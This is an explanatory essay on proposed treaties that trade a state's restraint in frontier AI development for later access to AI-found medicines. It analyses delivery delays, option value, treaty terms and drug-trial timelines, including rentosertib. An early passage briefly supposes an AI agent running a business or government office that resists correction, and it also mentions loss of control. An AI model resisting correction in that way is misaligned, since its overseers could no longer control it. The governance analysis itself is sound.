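# Giving up frontier AI now for AI-enabled discoveries later: the timing problem in benefit-sharing agreements

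## The proposed exchange and its two dates

Several researchers have proposed international agreements under which some states would agree not to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence in exchange for a share of what it yields, which could include medicines, materials and methods that AI helped to find. These states would have to hold back as soon as the agreement began, while the medicines would arrive later, perhaps by more than a decade, and some would never arrive.

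Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for as long as they lead the field. The term excludes a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, however good it is. A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies develop frontier AI and that would supply the promised benefits under an agreement. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) counted very few as of January 2025, mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to reach the frontier. Their report, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, was published by the research organisation GovAI.

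The case for keeping the number small starts from the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that frontier AI poses three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over the systems (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives examples of misuse and loss of control. A future model might help an attacker make a dangerous pathogen by guiding them through laboratory troubleshooting that now takes years of hands-on experience. An AI agent running a business or a government office might prove impossible to correct. Such harms cross borders, and competition makes them more likely, because a developer who wants to be first may accept more risk than is good for everyone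 else, and each additional state that joins the race gives the others another reason to hurry.

Having fewer developers affects Bengio's three threats differently. It leaves fewer places where an accident or a theft can happen, but it also concentrates power, and a state that stays out of frontier development has to trust the states that continue.

A state might also want something in return for economic reasons. O'Keefe expects AI to have strong winner-take-all tendencies, so the first countries to develop it could capture an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for the rest to catch up. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg opens an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation by noting that perceptions of AI's risks diverge sharply between the developed and the developing world. A government that isn't worried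 about runaway AI is unlikely to give up an industry to prevent it unless it gets enough in return.

### What a frontier state could share

A restraining state is a state that agrees not to develop frontier AI. Benefit sharing covers arrangements that give other countries access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Dennis and colleagues sort these arrangements by what changes hands:

- development resources, meaning computing power, technical talent, data and information about how to train models;
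- access to finished AI systems, through applications, programming interfaces or models that anyone may download;
- financial proceeds, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them.

This scheme has no separate row for AI-enabled discoveries, which are medicines, materials, methods or other inventions that AI helped to find or design. A state that receives a licence for one gets something AI helped to make, rather than the AI itself or money. The GovAI definition is broad enough to cover this, and Dennis and colleagues mention "useful technologies" alongside financial windfalls when they discuss how to calm an AI race. Licensed discoveries are closest to financial proceeds, at the far end of the chain that runs from chips to models to products, but unlike money, a licence for a tuberculosis drug cannot be put towards other needs such as roads.

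How soon a benefit can start depends largely on its position in that chain. A frontier state can grant computing credits, or access to an existing model, in the week the agreement takes effect. Profits have to be earned before anyone can share them, and a new medicine first has to get through research, trials and regulatory approval.

Some of the quickest things to hand over are also the riskiest. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement but keep the computing power or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would defeat the purpose of the bargain. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a shorter summary of the GovAI report, add that moving scarce resources away from the leading developers could slow progress at the frontier and delay its scientific benefits. So a frontier state that handed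 over computing power early might delay the promised discoveries. A licence to manufacture a drug carries neither risk. The frontier state can therefore promise discoveries more comfortably, since they can't be used to train a rival model and don't have to be delivered until later.

The value of the promise also depends on what would happen without it. Dennis and colleagues list redundancy among the weaknesses of benefit sharing, since markets may spread AI's benefits anyway. A successful drug would probably reach the restraining state eventually without an agreement. The state gains from signing only what the agreement adds, which may be earlier arrival, a lower price or a larger supply. Counting the drug's whole value would therefore overstate the value of the deal.

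### Who stops and who carries on

Proposals differ on which states must give up frontier AI development. A two-tier design lets the frontier states continue while other states abstain, whereas a general halt applies to every state.

"Chips for Peace" partly resembles the two-tier design. O'Keefe proposes a group, loosely modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to holding frontier AI within their borders to common safety standards, sharing its benefits, and keeping high-risk systems from non-members, partly through export controls on chips. He does not ask each member to give up frontier development. Dennis and colleagues come closer to asking for this when they suggest that a state might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying shared benefits than by entering a risky race. The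 Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, offers a milder version, advising the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning national computing power on the scale that frontier AI needs.

Under a two-tier agreement, companies and laboratories in the frontier states would make the discoveries, using AI systems that keep improving. The state that gave up frontier AI would be entitled to those discoveries by contract. It could expect many of them, but it would depend entirely on the states that had been free to pull ahead.

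A general halt changes who produces what, because it binds the leading states too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of AI training runs and stopping dangerous research, while people everywhere keep their access to current, safe applications. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) of the plan argues that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. On that view, two developers are no safer than twenty, so the plan makes no exception for the leaders.

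After such a halt, discoveries would come from scientists in any country who used the AI systems that existed when the halt began. No state would be allowed to stay ahead, so states would have weaker claims on one another. The frontier states would arguably be giving up the most. There might also be fewer discoveries than under a two-tier agreement. The size of the difference would depend on whether science is short of good ideas, which better models might supply, or short of the trials that test them.

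Some drafts propose a third arrangement, between these two. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several plans under which only a joint international laboratory could build systems beyond a certain size or level of risk. The member states would presumably own the results jointly and have to agree on how to divide them. The timing problem is most severe in the two-tier design, because one side accepts restraint from the start in exchange for the other side's promise.

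### One state, one medicine

In a hypothetical case, a middle-income state has a small national programme to build a frontier model and many cases of drug-resistant tuberculosis. It signs a two-tier agreement in which the frontier state promises a free licence for any tuberculosis drug that its companies find using AI.

| Year | What happens | Years of restraint so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The agreement takes effect and the state closes its programme | 0 |
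| 2029 | A company in the frontier state finds a promising compound with AI | 2 |
| 2031 | The first trials in people begin | 4 |
| 2037 | The frontier state's regulator approves the drug | 10 |
| 2040 | The restraining state's regulator approves it | 13 |
| 2041 | Clinics across the restraining state use it | 14 |

Restraint starts in 2027, and the benefit arrives in 2041. The 14 years between these dates are the delivery delay, the time from the start of restraint to the first wide use of a promised discovery in the restraining state. Three of those years are registration lag, the time between a medicine's first approval anywhere and its approval in a given country.

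Delay makes the promised treatment worth less to the restraining state, even if everybody is certain that the drug will work and the frontier state will keep its word. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future benefit counts for less than a present one, and present value is what the benefit is worth today after discounting. At a rate of 5 per cent, treatment worth $100 million in 2041 has a present value in 2027 of 100 / 1.05^14, or about $50 million.

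The compound may turn out to be useless or toxic. Technical risk is the chance that a promised discovery fails in research, trials or regulatory review, and it can leave the restraining state with nothing even if the frontier state honours every clause. If the drug fails in 2035, the restraining state will have given eight years of restraint that it cannot get back. A real discovery from 2026 is roughly at the stage shown in the table's 2029 row, and no patient can use it yet. Xinhua reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Security Council about a newly discovered molecular machine that he said could potentially be a new gene-editing mechanism, with applications in gene therapy.

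Default risk is the chance that the discovery exists but the supplier does not deliver it. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could renege, which might leave a country that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before. People have withheld working inventions even when no treaty was involved. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Mothers and children went on dying because of this commercial decision, long after the technical work was finished. Other doctors learned of such a device only in 1723, when a Flemish surgeon who had invented his own version showed it in public.

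Delay, technical risk and default risk are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Faster trials could move delivery earlier than 2041, but they do not bind a supplier that has changed its mind. A contract with real penalties discourages default but does not help if the compound proves toxic. If the frontier state promises ten drugs instead of one, at least one is more likely to arrive, though each still has to go through its own trials. An interim payment addresses the delay directly. It is money, services or goods that the restraining state receives between the start of restraint and the arrival of the promised discoveries, and keeps even if the drug never arrives.

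### The proposals so far, and the diplomacy

Advocates of offering benefits as an inducement have written much about what to share and little about when. O'Keefe describes benefit sharing as compensation for the burdens of regulation and nonproliferation. His list of possible forms includes subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. He gives no date for any of these, and the list does not include new medicines.

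Dennis and colleagues argue that a promise to share benefits could persuade a state to invest less in its own AI if the promise is credible, but they do not say when it would be kept. They urge interested governments and institutions to start some low-risk measures immediately, such as funding basic digital infrastructure. However, they recommend these measures as development policy, and even a state that had built no AI could receive them.

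In December 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines the redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Its summary describes what the states of the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world, need to have in place before they can use the benefits, but does not discuss dates. In the invented case, these prerequisites apply to the last rows of the table, where an approved drug still has to reach the clinics.

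*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, comes closer to naming a deadline. It asks what redistribution mechanisms governments or others could set up within 6 to 18 months, before AI's disruptive effects arrive. Even if these mechanisms were in place by then, a health ministry still would not know when to expect a medicine.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would object to the terms of the trade. They argue that everyone already has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to make it. If they are right, a frontier state that demands restraint in exchange for medicines is putting a condition on something it already owes. A government that shares their view may still sign, but it will not see the offer as generous.

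As of December 2026 no state has signed such an exchange, and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one. Their talks concern safety rules. In September more than 20 leaders asked for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, then proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety and said it was too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a possible venue for discussing an exchange. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026), and Dennis and colleagues had already suggested using it to discuss benefit sharing.

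On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes his call "to begin discussions", so the process is still some way from a draft text. The same dispatch mentions one inducement, market access, which French President Emmanuel Macron argued should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, signed by 18 heads of state and government. Governments can grant market access at once, which is an advantage.

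Either design would need the United States and China. In September, the two agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but that the race for AI supremacy would go on, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes the commitment on military decisions. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues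 (2026) published the conference version of their treaty proposal in July, they conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist.

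## What a state gives up, and from when

A state that gives up frontier AI is restrained from the start, but most of its losses come later. It may lose current investment and jobs, future income, some of its security, and the option to start a programme at another time. How much it loses, and when, depends on whether it had a programme to stop.

South Korea has only just acquired a state-funded frontier AI project. In October 2026 its science ministry announced that it would put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public equity into a frontier model (The Korea Times, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data, and participating companies would have to match the state's money. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data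 and talent (The Korea Times, *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, 2026). The ministry may pick the lead developer in February 2027, and work starts in March (The Standard, *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*).

### With a programme and without one

If South Korea signed a two-tier agreement in January 2027, its frontier project would be cancelled before it started, and the government would still have the 4.7 trillion won budgeted for it. The budget is therefore a poor measure of the loss. The country would lose the difference between what the model would have earned and what the same money could earn elsewhere, plus whatever the teams had already spent on preparing.

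Some of the engineers could move to work that the agreement doesn't restrict. The science ministry's budget proposal allocated 5.6 trillion of its 9.4 trillion won for AI to top-tier models and related technology (Seo (2026), *Science ministry to put 9.4 trillion won into AI next year*, in Korean). The other 3.8 trillion won covered areas such as AI services, university programmes and data-centre technology. One item was a public chatbot service for about 10 million daily users, at 250 billion won. The industry ministry has another 3.7 trillion won for AI and related projects in 2027, more than double this year's sum (The Korea Times, *Industry ministry's budget set at $10.1 bil. next year* (2026)).

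Any lost income would come later. The government chose to buy equity so that the public could share in the returns, but there will be no returns until the model exists and customers pay for it, which they may not do. When the ministry launched an earlier competition for a national model, some industry observers warned that the market could ignore Korean models that fell short of global standards, and some experts preferred specialised models for manufacturing and healthcare (The Dong-Ilbo, *Sovereign AI effort demands both speed and substance*, 2025). If the sceptics are right, South Korea would lose little income through restraint and would keep the better business, specialised models. The government evidently disagrees. Partly to counter low growth, it has budgeted 21.3 trillion won for semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots (Jun, *Gov't bets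 big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*, 2026).

The loss of security is harder to value in money. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wants a sovereign frontier model so that South Korea does not become subordinate to other nations (The Korea Times, *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model*, 2026). In 2025 ministry officials gave more practical reasons for ending the reliance on foreign suppliers, including data leaks, service outages and price rises. South Korea already faces these risks, but an agreement would block its plan to escape them. The country could still run a freely downloadable model on its own computers to protect itself from outages and leaks, but that model could fall behind those of a hostile state.

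A state with no developer and no public programme has no project to cancel, and it depends on foreign models before and after it signs. It may still be able to influence how companies deploy their models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has this leverage through its market, regional influence or regulation. Promising not to build frontier AI would not remove that leverage. The study also cites Leicht's argument that the wish for sovereign AI is a miscalibrated reflex that leaves such states on a "permanent periphery". If Leicht is right, governments overrate what they would be giving up.

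### What two drafts would forbid

What a state gives up also depends on the agreement's wording. In MIRI's draft agreement for a general halt, Scher and colleagues set limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Code and data reported in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
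| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body makes an exception, for instance for medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

South Korea's project would far exceed the threshold. It is meant to compete with leading Chinese open models, and DeepSeek-R1, already an old model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The authors estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would need a little over a day to do the same, and South Korea intends to buy a much newer chip.

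Owners of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to place them in declared facilities within 120 days and accept monitoring. They could keep running their existing models. South Korea, for example, could keep its public chatbot and the diagnostic software in its hospitals.

The first loss would probably be income from chips. MIRI explains that the draft restricts research into more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. The draft's governing council, initially the United States and China, could also cap annual production of AI chips. South Korea is one of a handful of countries that hold key parts of the chip supply chain. A cap could reduce the earnings of existing factories, whereas the ban on large training runs would stop a model that nobody has begun to train. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would impose costs on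 industry and financial markets. In a two-tier agreement, the frontier states would keep buying chips, so this loss might not arise.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much lighter arrangement called a Secure Chips Agreement. An international AI agency would set safeguards for frontier development, and only states that complied could buy state-of-the-art AI chips in bulk and train frontier models. The rule would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips, so ordinary computing would continue unchanged. South Korea could pursue its project if it regulated the training runs properly, tracked its chips and stopped exporting them to states that did not comply.

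A state that stayed outside Belfield's plan would feel the effects within a few years, because AI chips go out of date too fast for a stockpile to be of much use. Belfield expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits. Even a state with no programme would have to set up a regulatory regime before it could import the best chips in quantity. Under the plan, states accept supervision but don't have to abstain from frontier AI, so a state that complies gives up much less than one that abstains, and has less reason to ask for medicines in return.

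### The option to start later

A country with no frontier AI programme gives up the chance to change its mind when it promises not to start one. That chance has value even if starting today would be foolish. A frontier state would therefore be wrong to object that the country loses nothing by its promise and so should receive nothing for it.

Suppose a national programme costs $4 billion. It will return $10 billion if conditions in five years favour it, perhaps because foreign suppliers have raised their prices, and $1 billion if they don't. The chance of favourable conditions is 1 in 4. A government that started today would expect a return of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = $3.25 billion, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't start. If it waits until it knows the conditions, it spends the $4 billion only if they are favourable, so its expected gain is 0.25 × (10 − 4) = $1.5 billion. (These figures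 ignore discounting.) If the government signs a permanent ban, it loses that expected gain on the day it signs, even though no laboratory closes and officials notice no change.

If the good case has only a 1 in 100 chance, the same calculation values the option at only $60 million. Many states are probably closer to this low value, because frontier development is so expensive. Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than even South Korea's $3.5 billion. A frontier state would also struggle to check the claim, since only the restraining state knows how likely it was to start, and it has an incentive to exaggerate.

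A latecomer may not need the best model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Many states could then afford to match today's leading systems, though not the leading systems of that time. A promise to stay away from frontier AI as it moves would still allow this cheaper option. MIRI's draft would mostly rule out this option, because it restricts research that reduces the computing needed and lets the technical body lower the limits if algorithms improve anyway.

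### Lower risk as an immediate benefit

If AI development is dangerous, restraint also gives a state some protection from catastrophe in the first year, long before any new medicine arrives.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, use game theory to argue that this benefit could be large enough to make a pause worthwhile in itself. In their model, two superpowers each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. The harm from losing control, C, falls on the developer and its rival alike. In a simplified case with one developer that is certain to win, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7. A developer that thinks a catastrophe would be more than six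 times as bad as victory would be good should therefore stop, even without compensation.

With two players, the result also depends on how far apart they are and what the winner gains. In some cases, each side would pause if it could trust the other. In others, the leader pauses but the laggard continues, because it sees a chance to overtake and fears a catastrophe less. Roussel and colleagues concede that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing.

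If the United States and China stopped developing frontier AI, every country would be safer, including those that had refused to sign. A smaller state with no programme of its own barely changes the risk by promising to abstain, so the frontier states can't present its greater safety as something it gets in return for the promise. They could make that case more convincingly to a state whose refusal would cause the whole agreement to fail. Scher and colleagues deal with free riders mainly by denying AI chips to states that stay out. The immediate gain in safety is also smaller in a two-tier agreement, because the leading developers continue their work.

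### When restraint ends

A short period of restraint may barely reduce the option's value. In the example, the state would lose nothing from a ban that ended after five years, since it would not have started earlier. If the ban lasted ten years, and a late start halved the return in the good case to $5 billion, the option would be worth 0.25 × (5 − 4) = $0.25 billion, a loss of $1.25 billion. South Korea's loss would begin sooner, because it had meant to start in 2027. Its teams would disperse, and any chips it had bought would age.

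MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades, with a review conference every three years. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the other parties could take steps to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A state in that position would have lost the option to build it, even if it had a legal right to withdraw.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which examines how a cap on training might end, proposes a very different timetable. It recommends a first term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions, which must be met before the parties raise the cap. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or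 end it. Any party could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up and starting to build one. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and the parties should be free to respond before the newcomer overtakes them. The notice period is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites.

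Finke did not design his terms for exchanging restraint for medicines, and they suit such an exchange badly. Under them, the tuberculosis agreement that took effect in 2027 could expire in 2032, when the drug would have been in human trials for about a year. Its first approval would still be five years away, and its use in clinics across the restraining state nine years away. Even if the agreement were extended to 2034, it would end seven years before those clinics used the drug. The frontier state could also withdraw much earlier, on four months' notice, if it decided that a rival's new data centre was an extraordinary event.

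Finke notes that older treaties had longer terms, with 15 years for the START treaty on nuclear arms and an initial 25 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either would cover the 14 years in the example. A term of that length would bind both sides until the drug arrived, but the restraining state would give up far more. The alternative is a short period of restraint and a duty to supply that outlasts it. Five years without a frontier programme would then earn a right to any drug found in those years, whenever regulators approved it. After those five years, however, the restraining state would be relying on a promise and could no longer threaten to end its restraint if the promise were broken.

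## The years between a discovery and its use

A duty to supply has to last until patients can use the promised discovery. Developing a medicine usually takes 10 to 15 years and costs around $2.6 billion, according to *Trained Immunity*, a review with a guide to drug development. Patients in a country that did not develop the drug generally wait longer, because each country approves and buys medicines separately.

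### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs act on a target, a molecule that the disease depends on, either in the body or in a germ. Researchers choose the target, find a compound that acts on it, and test the compound in cells and animals, then in people in three phases. A regulator then examines the results and decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

| Step | What it has to establish | Typical time |
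|---|---|---|
| Target and candidate | Which molecule to act on, and which compound does it well enough to develop | 3 to 5 years |
| Safety tests in animals | Whether the candidate is safe enough to give to people | About 1 year |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dosage, in 20 to 80 people | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | Whether it seems to work and at what dose, in 100 to 300 patients | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | Benefits and side effects compared with existing treatment, usually in many more patients | 3.3 years |
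| Regulatory review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 1.3 years |

The trial sizes come from *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery*. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the times for trials and review, which cover 2011 to 2020 and add up to 10.5 years. BIO, the US biotechnology industry's trade association, published the same average for that decade. Singh (2026) gives three to four years for the first step by traditional methods in *AI in drug discovery*, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five. The year for animal tests is roughly how long they took for rentosertib, a lung drug whose history is described below.

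Other counts of the clinical years differ somewhat. "Valuation of Medical Innovation" also cites a median of 8.3 years for innovative drugs. IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells data to drug makers, found a median of 10 years in 2025 (*Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval*, 2026). One of its executives, Brian O'Dwyer, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024 in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), so development sped up in 2024 before slowing again in 2025. The size of the 2024 drop is uncertain, since IQVIA's earlier *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) put that year's figure at 9.3 years.

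The hypothetical tuberculosis drug was quick by these standards, taking six years from first trial to first approval. If it took IQVIA's median time, it would win approval in 2041 instead of 2037, and clinics across the restraining state would use it in 2045, 18 years after restraint began. A 15-year agreement would have expired by then.

### Why the steps are slow

Choosing a drug target is hard because researchers don't fully understand the causes of many diseases, and a mistake can go unnoticed for years. A programme with the wrong target often fails only in Phase 2 trials, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024). Phase 2 has the lowest success rate of any phase, at 28 per cent in Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024).

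Once they have a target, chemists make, test and alter compounds, often many times. A compound that hits the target may still dissolve badly, or the liver may destroy it before it can act. The length of the animal tests depends on how long people will take the drug. Under international guidelines, a medicine that patients take for more than three months generally needs six months of dosing in rodents and nine in another species. A treatment of two weeks or less needs about a month. Companies can run the longest studies alongside the early human trials, so not all of that time adds to the wait.

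The length of a human trial depends mainly on how fast researchers can enrol patients and how long they must follow the last one. O'Dwyer reports that enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. More money can shorten enrolment by paying for more hospitals, but follow-up must last as long as the outcome takes to appear. A trial that measures how much a drug slows a decline over one year must run for at least a year after the last patient joins, however many hospitals take part.

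Between trials, the company analyses its results, decides whether to risk a larger sum, agrees on a dose and a design with regulators, and signs up hospitals. IQVIA's 2025 R&D trends report found that these gaps added about 17 months to a typical programme. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* reports that they grew by three months in 2025. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, attributes that year's slowdown to the longer gaps and longer trials.

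Regulators can approve some drugs sooner. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. These drugs finish clinical development about three years sooner, according to "Valuation of Medical Innovation", but doctors then prescribe them on weaker evidence.

### Rentosertib, a drug for a slow disease

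Rentosertib, a drug discovered with AI, shows how these steps fit together. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and has a median survival of three to four years. Existing drugs slow the disease but do not stop it. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used AI to find both the drug's target and the molecule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 2019 | Insilico starts looking for a target |
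| Early 2021 | It chooses the candidate |
| Late 2021 | First tests in people |
| June 2023 | First patients join the Phase 2a trial |
| August 2024 | The last patient completes it |
| September 2026 | First patient in Phase 3 |
| End of 2029 | Expected end of Phase 3 |

Insilico's software ranked genes by combining data from patients' tissue, networks of known biological links, and text from papers, trials and grant applications. Filters kept only certain classes of protein that a small molecule could reach and that few others had studied for the disease. An enzyme called TNIK ranked first. A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in that enzyme. The early molecules bound to it tightly, but they dissolved poorly, and tests with liver extracts showed that the body would clear them too fast, so the chemists had to improve them.

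Ren and colleagues, most of them at Insilico, report that going from target discovery to a drug candidate took roughly 18 months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* notes that both this figure and the cost of about $150,000 are self-reported. If the timeline is right, the company saved one and a half to three and a half years compared with the usual three to five. The first tests in people came about 30 months after the project began, according to *AI Meets IPF*, an account of the project from Insilico. The company moved on to patients after a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers and a separate one in China.

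#### The 71-patient trial

Phase 2a is the first, smaller part of Phase 2, in which researchers look for early signs that a drug works. Insilico's trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups of 18 took rentosertib (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day), and 17 patients took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. About half the patients also took one of the existing drugs.

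The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. After 12 weeks it had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fallen by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The difference between the groups is 118.7 mL, which would matter to patients, since "TechBio 3.0" puts the smallest clinically important difference at about 80 mL. "Generative Artificial Intelligence" describes the 98.4 mL as an improvement over placebo, but it is the change from the patients' own starting point.

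With so few patients, however, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Those intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 130 mL either way for the difference between the groups, so the trial cannot rule out that the drug has no effect on lung capacity. The measurement is also noisy. In two patients, readings taken before treatment differed by more than 600 mL, about five times the apparent benefit.

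Insilico judged the side effects manageable and found similar rates of adverse events in all four groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects. Twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug stays safe and effective in people who may take it for years.

#### The Phase 3 trial

The Phase 2a trial of rentosertib took only 14 months, but two years passed between the last patient's exit from that trial and the first dose in Phase 3. Insilico Medicine announced the start of Phase 3 on 7 July 2026 in *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), and announced the first dose two months later.

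The new trial will compare 52 weeks of rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Its main measure is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity, and the researchers will also record the time until patients' disease first worsens. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial should run until the end of 2029.

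That date looks reasonable given the pace of the earlier trial, which enrolled its 71 patients in nine months. If the 47 centres enrol patients at the same rate per site, they will need about 19 months to reach 320. The last patient would finish a year later, in about April 2029, which leaves eight months for centres that open late or recruit slowly. Even with ten times as many centres, the trial would take more than a year, because each patient takes a year to finish.

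Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects final approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 "under favorable conditions", or between September 2029 and September 2030. The trial is due to end after the earlier date and about nine months before the later one. Analysis and a review of average length would push approval into 2031. Rentosertib would then have taken 11 or 12 years from the search for a target to its first approval, even with the fast start.

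That first approval would probably come in China. Regulators elsewhere may want evidence from other populations before they rely on a trial from one country. Insilico has a separate Phase 2a trial in the United States, planned for 60 patients, but that is still far from Phase 3. Boehringer Ingelheim tested nerandomilast, a drug for the same disease, in a 52-week Phase 3 trial that enrolled 1,177 patients from 36 countries (AJMC, 2025). A trial of that kind is harder to organise, but it gives many more regulators data from patients in their own countries.

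### Mprosevir and acute infections

China has already approved one drug that AI helped to find, and its development was much faster than rentosertib's. In September 2026 Westlake University announced that China's regulator had conditionally approved mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults that the university developed with two partner organisations. According to Global Times, the team took three and a half years to get from the initial discovery of the candidate to the end of the clinical trials. Rentosertib will need almost nine years for roughly the same stages.

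AI had a narrower role in this project. The researchers began with a library of 49 billion compounds, each tagged with a piece of DNA so that they could search the whole mixture at once. The search yielded more than 100 promising compounds. An AI model narrowed these to nine within days, and six of the nine were highly active in lab tests. The team chose one as the lead and spent the next two years improving it and taking it through animal studies and human trials, again with help from AI.

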